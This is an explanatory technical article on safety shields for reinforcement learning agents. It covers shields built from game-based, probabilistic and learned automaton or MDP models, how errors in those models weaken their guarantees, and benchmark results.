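# Safety shields for reinforcement learning built from learned, sampled or approximate environment models

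## What a shield is and why its model of the environment matters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, or episodes, it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Errors made while learning can do damage. A warehouse robot, for example, might have to hit a shelf before it learns to steer around shelves. Designers can attach a penalty to accidents, but the agent learns about the penalty by having an accident.

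A safety shield restricts an agent to actions that are safe according to a model of the environment and a formal statement of what must never happen. Bloem and others proposed shields for control systems in 2015, working in formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to learning agents. Its shield works regardless of how the agent learns, whether the agent uses a small lookup table or a neural network that nobody can inspect. But the shield depends entirely on the model, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing shields typically assume the safety-relevant dynamics are known, which is rarely true in practice.

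### A slippery floor

For example, an agent might have to cross a floor of two rows with four tiles each. The lower row runs from the start tile over two ice tiles to the goal, with lava along its lower edge. The upper row is dry. Whenever the agent tries to leave an ice tile, it slides into the lava with probability 0.1 and otherwise moves as intended. The short route takes three moves across the ice, and the long route takes five moves over the dry row.

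The standard mathematical description of such a world is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions and, for each state s and action a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) for every next state s′. Here the states are the tiles, and choosing east on the first ice tile leads to the second ice tile with probability 0.9 and to the lava with probability 0.1. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on the route the agent took. The transition graph leaves out the probabilities and records only which next states are possible after each state and action.

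A safety specification states what must never happen, often in temporal logic, a notation for claims about sequences of events. For the floor it is "always not lava". A specification can also depend on past events. Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank whose valve, once it opens or closes, must stay that way for at least three seconds. These are all safety specifications because any violation shows up after finitely many steps.

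*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) tests its shielding software on the "slippery cliff", a larger environment similar to this floor, also with a slip probability of 0.1. Unshielded agents, with a penalty of −1 for lava, learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training. Agents with shields that capped the risk of each action at 1% or 0.1% had few accidents.

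### Safe against every possible move

Alshiekh and colleagues leave out probabilities and treat the situation as a two-player game. The agent's side picks an action, and the environment, acting as an adversary, then picks any outcome the model permits. The agent's side wins if the play never reaches an unsafe state.

The algorithm solves the game by working backwards from the lava. It marks the lava tiles, then marks every tile where each action available to the agent could lead to a marked tile, and repeats this second step until it finds no new tiles. The unmarked tiles form the winning region, and the shield allows exactly those actions whose possible outcomes all stay inside it. On the slippery floor, the algorithm marks both ice tiles in its first pass because the agent could slide into the lava from either one. The start tile stays unmarked because the path north has no ice. The shield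 therefore keeps the agent off the ice.

The water tank shows why the backward reasoning matters. The tank holds 100 litres. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres per second flow in and there may be no outflow. Since an open valve has to stay open for three seconds, the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres, even though the tank is not yet full. The game had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then break the specification no matter what the agent did.

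The drawback is that a slip with probability 0.1 counts the same as one with probability one in a billion. If the start tile were icy, it would be outside the winning region, and no action from it would count as safe.

### Limits on the risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, put the probabilities back. Their shield asks how likely an accident is within the next h steps, the horizon, if the agent takes a given action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. One minus that risk is the safety value of the action. It follows from a recursion:

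Q(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, h − 1), summed over all next states s′

V(s, h) = the largest Q(s, a, h) over all actions a

with V = 0 for every unsafe state and V(s, 0) = 1 for every other state. Q is the safety value of an action, V that of the best action in a state. A program called a probabilistic model checker fills in the numbers from short horizons to long ones. For "first ice tile, east" with two steps to go, the agent reaches the second ice tile with probability 0.9 and survives its next move from there with probability 0.9, which gives 0.81.

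| Tile and action | Safety value, horizon 1 | Safety value, horizon 2 or more | Risk, horizon 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, north onto the dry row | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Start, east onto the ice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| First ice tile, north | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| First ice tile, east | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

With a horizon of one step, walking onto the ice looks perfectly safe, because the slide can only happen on the following move. A horizon that is too short misses such dangers. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how an unlikely event becomes nearly certain over a very long horizon, which makes the shield almost as strict as the game.

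Könighofer and colleagues use the simplest rule for how much risk to allow, an absolute limit ε on the risk of each action. With ε = 5%, the shield blocks the step onto the ice. If the agent is already on the ice, no action is within the limit, so Pranger and Könighofer let the shield allow the least dangerous one, here north. However, limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run, even when the model is exact. With ε = 10%, the agent could step on and off the ice repeatedly and stay within the limit each time.

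Jansen and colleagues instead compare each action with the safest available one. Their shield allows an action if c times its risk is no larger than the lowest risk in that state, where c is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. At c = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at c = 0 the shield blocks nothing. On the first ice tile, c = 0.5 lets the agent go east (half of 0.19 is below 0.1), while c = 0.6 does not. The agent always has at least one allowed action, but if every action in a state is very risky, the shield still allows a very risky one. They also discuss an absolute limit that assumes the worst possible choices after the current action. It would give a stronger guarantee but may leave the agent with no allowed action.

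Jansen and colleagues tried the relative rule on the arcade game Pac-Man with a horizon of ten steps. Leaving out everything irrelevant to safety, such as which dots Pac-Man has already eaten, shrank the model of one maze from about 10^50 states to about 10^12. A reduced model like this, which keeps only what matters for safety and groups real states together, is called an abstraction. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of training games won from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, though the shield improved its scores. They explain that looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded.

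### Masking and overwriting

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues call "preemptive", gives the agent a list of allowed actions, called a mask, to choose from. A post-shield, which they call "post-posed", checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

Masking lets the agent choose among the safe actions, but the learning algorithm has to accept a mask. Overwriting works with any algorithm, and even with a trained policy that no longer learns. It can disturb training, however, because the environment responds to a different action from the one the agent proposed. Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the reward to the action that was executed. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. In the benchmarks of the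 survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), overwriting unsafe actions led to better learning than masking them. The safety guarantee is the same either way, because both arrangements use the same computed risks.

### What the guarantee depends on

Every guarantee so far is conditional. Alshiekh and colleagues state explicitly that their abstraction must permit every behaviour the real environment can show. If the environment does something else, this counts as a win for the agent's side, and the game moves to what they call a "paradise state". This convention is sensible because no one can plan for moves that the model rules out, but the shield blocks nothing from that state on. The proof therefore establishes that the agent can violate the specification only after the environment has departed from the model.

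The condition is just as strict for probabilistic shields, though less visible. Jansen and colleagues write that the validity of the computed probabilities depends only on the quality of the model, and Könighofer and colleagues call the guarantees "always relative to the world model". *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) defines an environment as "compatible" if it conforms to the shield's assumptions, and the shield's guarantees do not cover any other environment.

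Alshiekh and colleagues gave the shield a precise abstraction of their grid worlds. Pranger and Könighofer generate the model and the environment from the same definition, so the two agree by construction. These results are good evidence that shields work when the model is right, but they cannot show what happens when it is wrong. Jansen and colleagues' Pac-Man experiment is somewhat closer to practice, because they estimated the ghosts' behaviour by counting moves in small training mazes.

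Probabilistic logic shielding needs no complete model of the environment, but it typically looks only one or a few steps ahead, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own method looks further ahead by training a critic, a learned estimator, to predict whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely. This replaces possible errors in the model with possible errors in the critic.

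### Four kinds of model error

A model mismatch is any difference between the shield's model and the real environment that affects safety. There are four kinds of mismatch, and they need different remedies.

The model may be missing a transition. If it lists the ice tiles as dry floor, both kinds of shield let the agent cross them, and the game's guarantee "against every possible move" no longer holds because the model omits the slip. Observation alone cannot rule out a missing transition. A slip with probability 1% goes unseen in 100 trials about 37% of the time, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that without further assumptions no number of trials proves a transition impossible. The usual workaround is to assume a minimum probability for every transition that exists, so that enough trials make it unlikely that one has gone unseen. The trials cannot justify that assumption,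 so it needs support from another source.

A probability in the model may be wrong. This does not affect the game, which does not use probabilities, but it does affect the risk that a threshold shield computes, and the error grows with the horizon. If the true slip probability is 8% and the model has 5%, the error for one move is three percentage points. For ten moves on ice, the true risk is 57% and the modelled risk is 40%. Jansen and colleagues give this accumulation as one reason for keeping horizons short. Overestimating the risk somewhat reduces the agent's reward, while underestimating it lets the agent take dangerous actions.

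Every abstraction treats some different states as one, and it may group states that behave differently. In the Pac-Man model, a ghost's behaviour depends on Pac-Man's rough zone, such as near or far and north or south, and not on his exact position. This assumption is plausible but can fail. Suppose a model treats two ice tiles as the same kind, though one has a slip risk of 1% and the other 9%. If both appear equally often in the data, the estimated risk settles at 5%, and a shield with a 5% limit allows both. More data of the same sort would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. A game-based shield tolerates coarse grouping as long as each group keeps every outcome that any of its members can have, but this makes the shield stricter.

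The environment may also have changed since the model was built. After a frost, for example, a floor model that was exact the day before is wrong, because all its data describe the floor before the frost. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles this case by writing down the assumptions about the environment, checking them while the system runs and repairing the specification when one fails. (GR(1) is a class of specifications of the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the system satisfies those guarantees".) The check catches only violations of assumptions that someone thought to write down.

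### Twenty trials on the ice

A model's probabilities can be wrong even when everything else in it is right. Suppose the model has the correct tiles and transitions, the floor never changes, and only the slip probability is unknown. An engineer moves the robot off an ice tile n times and counts the slides. The share of moves that ended in a slide is a point estimate of the slip probability, a single number without an error margin. It differs from the true probability by chance, and this difference is the sampling error.

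Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, bounds it. For n independent trials with outcomes between 0 and 1, the observed average misses the true one by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for t gives the more useful form: with confidence 1 − δ, the error is at most

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The bound holds whatever the true probability is. Because n stands under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many trials.

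Now suppose the true slip risk is 8% and the shield's limit is 5%, so a correct shield would block the step onto the ice. The engineer runs 20 trials. No slides gives an estimate of 0%, and one slide gives 5%, which is still within the limit. The chance of no slides is 0.92^20, about 19%, and the chance of exactly one is about 33%. So about 52% of the time, a shield that uses the point estimate wrongly allows the step. If the shield is computed only once, before training, this mistake is not corrected later.

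With 100 trials, the shield still wrongly opens the tile about 18% of the time. Wrongly blocking a tile is less harmful and, with these numbers, rarer. A tile with a true risk of 3%, which the shield should open, produces two or more slides in 20 trials only about 12% of the time. In simulations by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, shields built on point estimates frequently missed the required level of safety at small and moderate sample sizes.

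With 20 trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 30 percentage points at 95% confidence, so one slide in 20 is compatible with a true risk of up to 35%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a tighter method for counts of successes and failures, still reaches 25%. A cautious shield would use the upper end of such a range instead of the point estimate, so after 20 trials it would keep the agent off the ice. Shields that put confidence intervals around a whole model use the same idea. Reducing Hoeffding's margin to three percentage points, the gap between 5% and 8%, takes about 2,050 trials.

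Those figures are for one action on one tile. On a floor with fifty such tiles and 20 trials on each, the point-estimate shield would wrongly allow the action on about 26 tiles on average. The engineer could treat all fifty as one kind of ice and pool the 1,000 trials, which would cut the margin from 30 percentage points to about four. The pooled estimate is reliable only if the tiles really are alike.

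## Dynamic shielding with a learned deterministic automaton

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) uses a program to decide which situations are alike, a decision the engineer had to make beforehand to pool the trials from fifty ice tiles. The shield starts without any model of the environment. While the agent trains, the program records each action and its outcome. It builds a small model from these records by treating two situations as the same when the records that follow them agree. It then computes a shield as if the model were correct, and repeats the procedure as more records come in.

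### Mealy machines

The model is a Mealy machine, an automaton that produces an output for each input. It has finite sets of states, inputs and outputs, and one start state. For a state s and an input x, a function E(s, x) gives the next state and a function Λ(s, x) gives the output. Both functions may be undefined for some inputs, because a learned machine has no entry for an input that nobody has tried in that state. Each input combines the agent's action with the environment's move, so the two-player game of Alshiekh and colleagues can be played on the machine.

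Waga and colleagues reuse the water tank from that earlier work, with slightly different flows. The states are the levels from 0 to 100 litres. In each step, 1 or 2 litres flow in if the valve is open and none if it is closed, while 0 or 1 litre flows out. The output is "low" when the tank is empty, "high" when it is full and "safe" otherwise. The agent cannot control the flows but can measure them, and together with the current level and the valve position, they determine the next level.

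### Learning the tank from three traces

To learn the machine, they use a variant of RPNI ("regular positive and negative inference"), an established algorithm that builds an automaton from recorded examples. A small version of the tank shows how the original algorithm works. Suppose every episode starts at 98 litres, the output reports the level after each step, and the rule about valve timing does not apply. Only three inputs occur: "fill" (valve open, 2 litres in, none out), "drain" (valve closed, 1 litre out) and "hold" (valve closed, no flow). The record contains three episodes:

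- fill, with the output high
- drain, fill, fill, with the outputs safe, safe, high
- hold, fill, with the outputs safe, high

The record does not include the level itself. RPNI first arranges the episodes in a prefix tree. The root represents the start of an episode, each input leads to a new node, and episodes that begin with the same inputs share a path until their inputs differ. Here the tree has seven nodes.

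The tree reproduces the record exactly but has no entry for any other sequence of inputs. Giantamidis and Tripakis (2016) measured the effect of these gaps in *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces*, using Moore machines, which differ from Mealy machines in that their output depends only on the state. For random machines with 150 states, a tree with its gaps filled in mechanically had 7,135 states and got no test trace entirely right. An algorithm that merged the tree's nodes recovered the original machine from the same data.

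RPNI merges two nodes only if they are compatible, meaning that treating them as one state never makes the same input produce two different outputs. Since the machine is deterministic, merging two nodes also means merging the nodes that follow them under the same input, so the compatibility check follows both branches as far as they overlap. RPNI goes through the tree from the root, shortest input sequences first, and compares each node with the states it has kept so far. It merges the node into a compatible state if it finds one and otherwise keeps the node as a new state.

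| Node (inputs so far) | True level | Recorded future | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (the root) | 98 | fill gives high | Becomes state A |
| drain | 97 | fill gives safe | Conflicts with A, becomes state B |
| fill | 100 | nothing | Merged into A |
| hold | 98 | fill gives high | Merged into A |
| drain, fill | 99 | fill gives high | Merged into A |

The other two nodes disappear along with their parents, leaving a machine with two states. The shield forbids opening the valve in A and allows it in B. After "hold, hold" the machine is still in A, so the shield keeps the valve closed even though no episode contains that sequence. Waga and colleagues use merging so that the shield can block some dangerous actions before the agent has tried them.

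But the last merge in the table is wrong. Because the machine treats 99 litres as 98, it predicts that another fill is safe after "drain, fill, drain". The level at that point is actually 98 litres, so another fill overflows the tank.

### Two changes to the standard method

The first change deals with transitions missing from the machine. Nobody has drained the tank twice in a row, so state B has no transition for "drain". The shield construction of Alshiekh and colleagues allows an action only if its possible outcomes stay in the winning region, and an action without any recorded outcome fails this condition. The shield would therefore forbid closing the valve in B just because nobody had done it there, and the agent could never try anything new.

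Waga and colleagues add a sink state, send every missing transition to it and count it as safe. This choice is optimistic, and a cautious shield would count the sink as unsafe. If an open valve has so far met only an inflow of 1 litre, the shield treats the unseen response of 2 litres as safe and allows the action. It still blocks an action that has caused an accident, because one bad response from the environment is enough to rule the action out, even if all the others lead to the sink. Every move from the sink leads back to it, so once an episode leaves the recorded part of the automaton, the shield blocks nothing for the rest of the episode. The "paradise state" of Alshiekh and colleagues has the same effect.

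The other change makes merging harder. Suppose the record contains only two one-step episodes, a fill that ended in "high" and a drain that ended in "safe". The node after the drain has no recorded future, so nothing contradicts merging it with the root, and the original RPNI merges them. In the resulting single-state machine, opening the valve can overflow the tank, so the shield keeps the valve closed however far the agent drains the tank. A fill after a drain would disprove the merge, but the shield no longer permits one, so the mistake lasts until the tank runs empty, which is itself an accident.

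Waga and colleagues therefore merge two nodes only if the records after both contain a common sequence of inputs and outputs longer than a threshold, called MinDepth. With this rule the node after the drain stays separate, a fill from there leads to the sink, and the agent may try it. The threshold depends on the longest permitted episode, L_max, and the average length of the episodes so far, L:

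MinDepth = the smaller of ⌈L_max − L⌉ / L and 5

where the brackets mean rounding up. In a driving benchmark with at most 45 steps per episode, the threshold is 4 while the average episode lasts 9 steps and 0.5 once it lasts 30. Merging thus becomes easier as the agent learns to survive longer. The rule fits less well where success ends the episode. An agent that reaches its goal quickly has short episodes too, and would keep the threshold high.

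MinDepth measures how long the shared record is, not how informative it is. In the table above, the wrong merge (99 litres with the root) and the correct one (hold with the root) each rest on one shared input. In the full tank, levels of 50 and 51 litres produce the same outputs over any 24 steps, far beyond the cap of 5. Waga and colleagues leave further study of the threshold to future work.

### The condition for safety

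The learned machine M′ abstracts the real system M if every input sequence possible in M is also possible in M′ and produces the same outputs there. By their safety theorem, a shield computed from such an M′ keeps M within the safety specification, whatever the environment does and whichever allowed actions the agent chooses. This follows because the game on M′ establishes that every path under the shield is safe, and every path of M also occurs in M′ with the same outputs.

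Alshiekh and colleagues placed the same condition on a hand-made model, but here it applies to a learned one. It fails early in training, because the sequences that lead to the sink are exactly those that M′ lacks. The theorem doesn't give the probability that the condition holds or the number of episodes after which to expect it. Users can't check the condition either, because that would require the correct model, which the method is supposed to do without.

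Automata theory specifies which data are sufficient. A characteristic sample is a set of traces that contains a shortest route to every state, extends each route by every possible input and, for states that differ, includes the inputs that show the difference. Giantamidis and Tripakis prove that their merging algorithm learns the correct machine from such a sample. They also give an example where the algorithm learned a wrong machine from five traces that covered every transition of a small machine but lacked the inputs that tell two of its states apart. By their bound, a tank with 101 levels and six possible inputs needs at most about 62,000 traces, if one ignores the valve's timing rule.

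### The shield restricts its own training data

Their algorithm is certain to find the right machine eventually if every possible input sequence occurs in the data, but a shield prevents some of those sequences. To tell 98 litres from 99, for example, the agent could open the valve and wait for an inflow of 1 litre with no outflow, which would fill the tank from 99 litres but not from 98. A shield that keeps the valve closed at both levels never lets the agent do this. Waga and colleagues acknowledge that their training data may lack a characteristic sample even in the limit.

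They argue that the shield still becomes safe if the learning algorithm eventually explores every action the shield allows and episodes are long enough to reach every state. The data will then eventually contain a characteristic sample of the part of the system that the agent can reach through allowed actions, which is the only part where the shield has to be right. In the small tank, the machine with the wrong merge allows "drain, fill, drain, fill", so the agent eventually does this and the tank overflows. Once this episode is in the data, RPNI can no longer merge 99 litres with the root and gives it a state of its own.

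So safety in the limit allows accidents during learning, and the argument does not bound their number. It also assumes that the shield stays fixed while the data accumulate, although each rebuild can change which actions the agent may take. The exploration assumption is hard to meet too, because learning algorithms usually explore less as they improve. A harmless action that the shield blocks by mistake may stay blocked forever, which reduces reward but not safety.

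### Safe padding

Waga and colleagues compared their method with plain reinforcement learning and with "safe padding" from *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020). Safe padding assumes that the agent knows roughly how its own actions move it and can see which states within a certain distance are unsafe. It uses observed transition frequencies as point estimates to compute the risk of each action a few steps ahead. For the later steps it assumes that the agent makes the worst possible choices, whereas the safety value assumes the best ones. It blocks actions whose risk reaches a set limit. As visits to a state accumulate, the horizon shrinks to one step and the agent's choice widens from the single safest action to all actions under the limit.

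Safe padding cut the share of training episodes that ended in an unsafe state from 36% to 0% in a slippery grid world and from 53% to 11% in Pac-Man. In the grid world, 15% of moves went to a random neighbouring tile or left the agent in place, but the agent started with the belief that every move succeeds. Hasanbeig and colleagues deliberately set the risk limit for the grid (82%) close to the true probability of a successful move (85%), and they advise a conservative setting where the environment is unknown.

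### Seven benchmarks

Waga and colleagues tested whether safe padding also helps when such knowledge is missing. They trained each of the three methods 30 times on each of seven benchmarks, 630 runs in all, for a fixed number of steps between 100,000 and 500,000. From each run they kept the controller that earned the highest average reward in regular tests and ran it for 30 episodes. The safe rate is the share of these episodes without an accident.

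| Benchmark | Accident episodes in training: plain | Safe padding | Dynamic shield | Change from plain to shield | Final safe rate, plain / shield | Minutes, plain / shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,723 | 2,057 | 38 | −99.6% | 0.57 / 1.00 | 6 / 10 |
| WaterTank | 1,884 | 1,892 | 177 | −91% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 31 / 101 |
| CarRacing | 180 | 141 | 42 | −77% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 128 / 209 |
| CliffWalk | 1,493 | 1,529 | 478 | −68% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 6 / 14 |
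| SideWalk | 374 | 428 | 273 | −27% | 0.93 / 0.89 | 13 / 107 |
| GridWorld | 6,996 | 7,322 | 5,623 | −20% | 0.80 / 0.73 | 3 / 76 |
| SelfDrivingCar | 6,403 | 6,455 | 5,662 | −12% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 14 / 168 |

The dynamic shield had the fewest accidents on average in every benchmark, but the gain varied widely. On SideWalk, accident counts varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 386 without a shield and 314 with one) that a difference of 100 could easily be chance. The gains on GridWorld and SelfDrivingCar were too large to be chance, but they were small in practical terms. In GridWorld, where a robot must reach a goal without touching the walls or another robot that moves randomly, the unshielded agent had an accident about every 14 steps and the shielded one about every 18.

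In GridWorld, the shield also led to a worse controller, lowering the safe rate from 0.80 to 0.73 and the mean reward from 0.37 to 0.07. Waga and colleagues suspect that merging caused useful actions to be labeled unsafe, so the shield kept the agent from exploring them. They consider the loss tolerable because there were fewer accidents in training. In Taxi, by contrast, the shield raised the final safe rate from 0.57 to 1.00.

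Safe padding did slightly worse than plain learning in five of the seven benchmarks. Waga and colleagues attribute this to how it handles states. It treats every observation as a separate state, so it learns nothing from an accident in one place about similar places. It also counts a state as safe only if every action from it is safe. Often it could not offer the agent any safe action, and the agent then explored as if it had no shield.

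The experiments needed no model of the environment, but designers used prior knowledge to choose the few facts the shield observes. In CarRacing, these are whether the car is on the road, on the grass or outside the arena, and whether the road bends left, bends right or runs straight. In SelfDrivingCar, they are the car's position on a grid of 60-by-60-pixel squares, its heading (one of eight) and whether it has just hit a wall. If the designers omit a fact that matters for safety, different situations look the same in the record. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a contrastive autoencoder, a neural network that learns a compressed representation of its input, instead of an automaton.

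In two benchmarks, the shield also learned to prevent a milder event than the accident that was counted. In the taxi benchmark, it learned from collisions with walls, each of which makes a breakdown more likely, but only breakdowns counted as accidents. In CarRacing, it learned from the car leaving the road, but an accident counted only if the car went on to spin endlessly. The shield could therefore learn from warning signs before a counted accident happened. Both benchmarks are among the three with the largest reductions, and this choice of event may partly explain why.

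### Running time

RPNI may have to compare every node of the tree with many others, and each comparison can cover a large part of the tree. For their own merging algorithm, Giantamidis and Tripakis derive a running time that grows with the cube of the total length of the traces. In dynamic shielding, the program rebuilds the machine repeatedly as the record grows.

The largest absolute increase in training time was about two and a half hours, on SelfDrivingCar. The largest relative increase was on GridWorld, which took roughly 26 times as long as plain training. CarRacing, whose simulation is already slow, took only 64% longer. Waga and colleagues find this acceptable for overnight training, but their benchmarks are small, and none has more than 500,000 steps.

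### The determinism assumption

RPNI requires that the same inputs always lead to the same output. If one episode records "east, east" with a slide into lava and another records "east, east" without one, no deterministic machine fits both. Randomness therefore has to be recorded as a move by the environment, as the flows are in the water tank. Waga and colleagues added "break" to the environment's moves to represent the taxi's random breakdowns. In the other benchmarks, they removed any randomness that the shield could not observe, and in CarRacing they fixed the track.

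This method could use the slippery-floor data only if a sensor reported each slip. Even then, the shield would ignore how rare slips are, as the original game does. Waga and colleagues name probabilistic models as a possible extension, and *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) learns such models for shields.

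## Iteratively learned Markov decision processes as the shield's model

In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Martin Tappler, Stefan Pranger and colleagues also build the shield from the agent's own records, but without assuming that the same inputs always lead to the same output. Their program learns both the states and the probabilities of a Markov decision process and computes safety values from it, so it can use data from the slippery floor without a sensor that reports slips.

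### The training loop

The program starts with a placeholder model, a single state in which every action leads back to that state. A shield computed from it allows everything, so the agent has no protection in the first round. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent trains for a fixed number of episodes under the current shield, and the program stores every episode.
2. The program reduces all episodes stored so far to what matters for safety and learns a new MDP from them.
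3. It computes the safety value of every action in the new MDP and replaces the old shield with one based on these values.

The reduction uses an observation function that the designers write beforehand. In the team's gridworlds, the agent knows its exact coordinates, but the shield's data contain only a tile's terrain and which of its four neighbours are pits, such as "terrain c, pit to the right". Distant tiles can share the same description, so experience on one can count for the others.

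Like the shield of Jansen and colleagues, the shield compares each action with the best one in the same state, but it uses safety values instead of risks. It allows an action if its safety value is at least λ times the best value, with λ = 0.95 in the experiments. On the slippery floor with a horizon of two steps, the step onto the ice has a safety value of 0.9 and the dry route has 1, so the shield blocks the step onto the ice. If the agent is already on the first ice tile, the best value is 0.9, the limit is 0.855, and the shield blocks the move east (0.81). Since no safety value exceeds 1, an action allowed at λ = 0.95 is, according to the model, at most five percentage points riskier than the safest one.

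### How IOALERGIA decides to merge

*Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) introduced the learning algorithm IOALERGIA. Like RPNI, it arranges the traces in a prefix tree and merges nodes with similar futures. The tree also records how many traces pass along each edge, because in a random system two visits to the same state can continue differently. The result is a deterministic labelled MDP. An action can have several outcomes, but each has its own observation, so a trace leads to exactly one state.

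Two nodes are compatible if they have the same observation, if the frequencies of every outcome after every action are close enough, and if the same holds for all pairs of nodes that follow them. Suppose an outcome occurred f₁ times in n₁ trials at one node and f₂ times in n₂ trials at the other. The frequencies are close enough if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (√(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂)) · √(½ ln(2/ε)).

The right-hand side is the sum of two Hoeffding margins, one for each node, at confidence 1 − ε. If the two nodes are the same state, each frequency lies within its margin of the same true value with probability at least 1 − ε. When both do, their difference cannot exceed the sum of the margins.

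The designer chooses the significance parameter ε. A smaller ε widens the margins, so the algorithm merges more nodes and produces a smaller model. The table shows the effect for two nodes with the same number of trials.

| ε | Largest tolerated difference after 100 trials each | Trials per node needed to separate 0% from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 percentage points | about 280 |
| 0.05 | 27 percentage points | about 740 |
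| 0.0001 | 45 percentage points | about 1,980 |

A large ε splits states that are really the same, leaving fewer data for each, while a small ε merges states that differ. Mao and colleagues describe ε as a bound on the probability of wrongly separating equal nodes. ε does not bound the probability of wrong merges, which are the more dangerous error for a shield. If a node has no data for an action, the test passes.

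For example, two nodes with the same observation might have 10,000 trials with no slips and 20 trials with 6 slips. At ε = 0.05, IOALERGIA tolerates a difference of 32 percentage points between their slip rates, so it merges them. The merged state has 6 slips in 10,020 trials, so a tile where the agent slipped in 30% of trials now has an estimated risk of 0.06%. This merge can't happen if the observation function gives the two tiles different observations, for example by including the terrain, which would distinguish ice from dry floor.

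Mao and colleagues set ε automatically by running the algorithm with different values and keeping the model with the best score on the Bayesian information criterion. This score is the logarithm of the data's probability under the model, minus a penalty for the model's size. The penalty for each extra state is ½ · (number of inputs) · (number of outputs) · log N, where N is the length of the data. With 4 moves, 10 observations and a million recorded symbols, the penalty is about 276 per state. Keeping the two nodes in the example apart would raise the log-probability by only about 38, so the criterion also favours merging them. Rare accidents have little effect on the score because it measures fit to all the data, and they make up little of it.

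Mao and colleagues run every test on the original tree, whose counts come directly from the data. The 2022 experiments used the implementation in AALpy, a software library for learning automata. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) describes a variant that compares nodes with the partly merged model, and notes that this violates the test's assumption of independent samples.

Once no more merges are possible, IOALERGIA divides the counts to get probabilities. These are point estimates without a margin for sampling error, so IOALERGIA treats a state with 20 trials the same as one with 20,000.

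### Following the agent on the learned model

The shield needs the current state of the learned MDP, so the program runs the model alongside the environment. Both begin each episode in their start states. After every move, the program turns the agent's new position into an observation and moves the model to the one successor with that observation. The shield then looks up the actions allowed in that state.

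This works only if the successor exists in the learned model. The agent may see an outcome that never occurred in the data, and the algorithm in *Automata Learning meets Shielding* has no rule for that case. If the new outcome is a pit, the episode ends and the next model includes it. If it is a harmless tile, the program can no longer track the agent's state. An implementation could keep the model in its previous state and apply the mask for the wrong tile, or it could allow every action until the episode ends, as the sink state of Waga and colleagues does. It could also stop the agent, which is the safest choice but ends the exploration that would supply the missing data.

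A wrong merge is harder to notice because the observations may still match the model when the agent is in a more dangerous state than the model indicates. The shield then gives the agent the wrong mask.

### Untried actions

The learned MDP also lacks transitions for actions that the agent has never tried in a state. During training, the program fills each gap with a self-loop, which leads back to the same state with probability 1. The team assumes that an untried action does not change how safe the state is. Like the safe sink state of Waga and colleagues, this optimistic assumption keeps exploration possible.

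When the shield uses a relative threshold, the self-loop can make it force the agent into a dangerous untried action. In the model, the agent could repeat the untried action forever without leaving its safe tile, so the action has the maximum safety value of 1. Suppose the agent on the first ice tile has tried every direction except south, where the lava is. South has a safety value of 1 and north has 0.9, which is below the limit of 0.95. The shield blocks north and the other risky moves, so the agent can only move south into the lava. After the accident, the next model has the correct entry for south. Neighbouring states are affected too, because a tile with an untried action appears safe to enter.

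This can happen only where every known action has an estimated risk above 5%. It should be rare in places the agent visits often, because the agent chose freely in the first round and will have tried most actions there.

For the final shield, which stays in place after training, the program models every untried action as leading to a state that violates the specification. The action therefore has a safety value of 0, and the shield blocks it unless nothing better is available. This caution does less harm than it would during training, because the agent no longer needs to explore. The rule applies only to actions with no trials, so an action that the agent tried once without an accident has an estimated safety of 100%.

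### Results in 24 gridworlds

The team tested the method on 24 gridworlds with slippery tiles, made from three layouts in eight sizes each. The agent earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a pit and lost half a point per step. Some maps also had intermediate goals worth 20 points. Each run had 30 rounds of 1,000 episodes, with at most 200 steps per episode, and the team repeated every experiment 30 times with and without the shield. After each round, they switched off random exploration and measured the average reward over 1,000 further episodes. The agent used a table of action values instead of a neural network, and all experiments ran on an ordinary desktop computer.

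| Layout | Three smallest maps | Larger maps |
|---|---|---|
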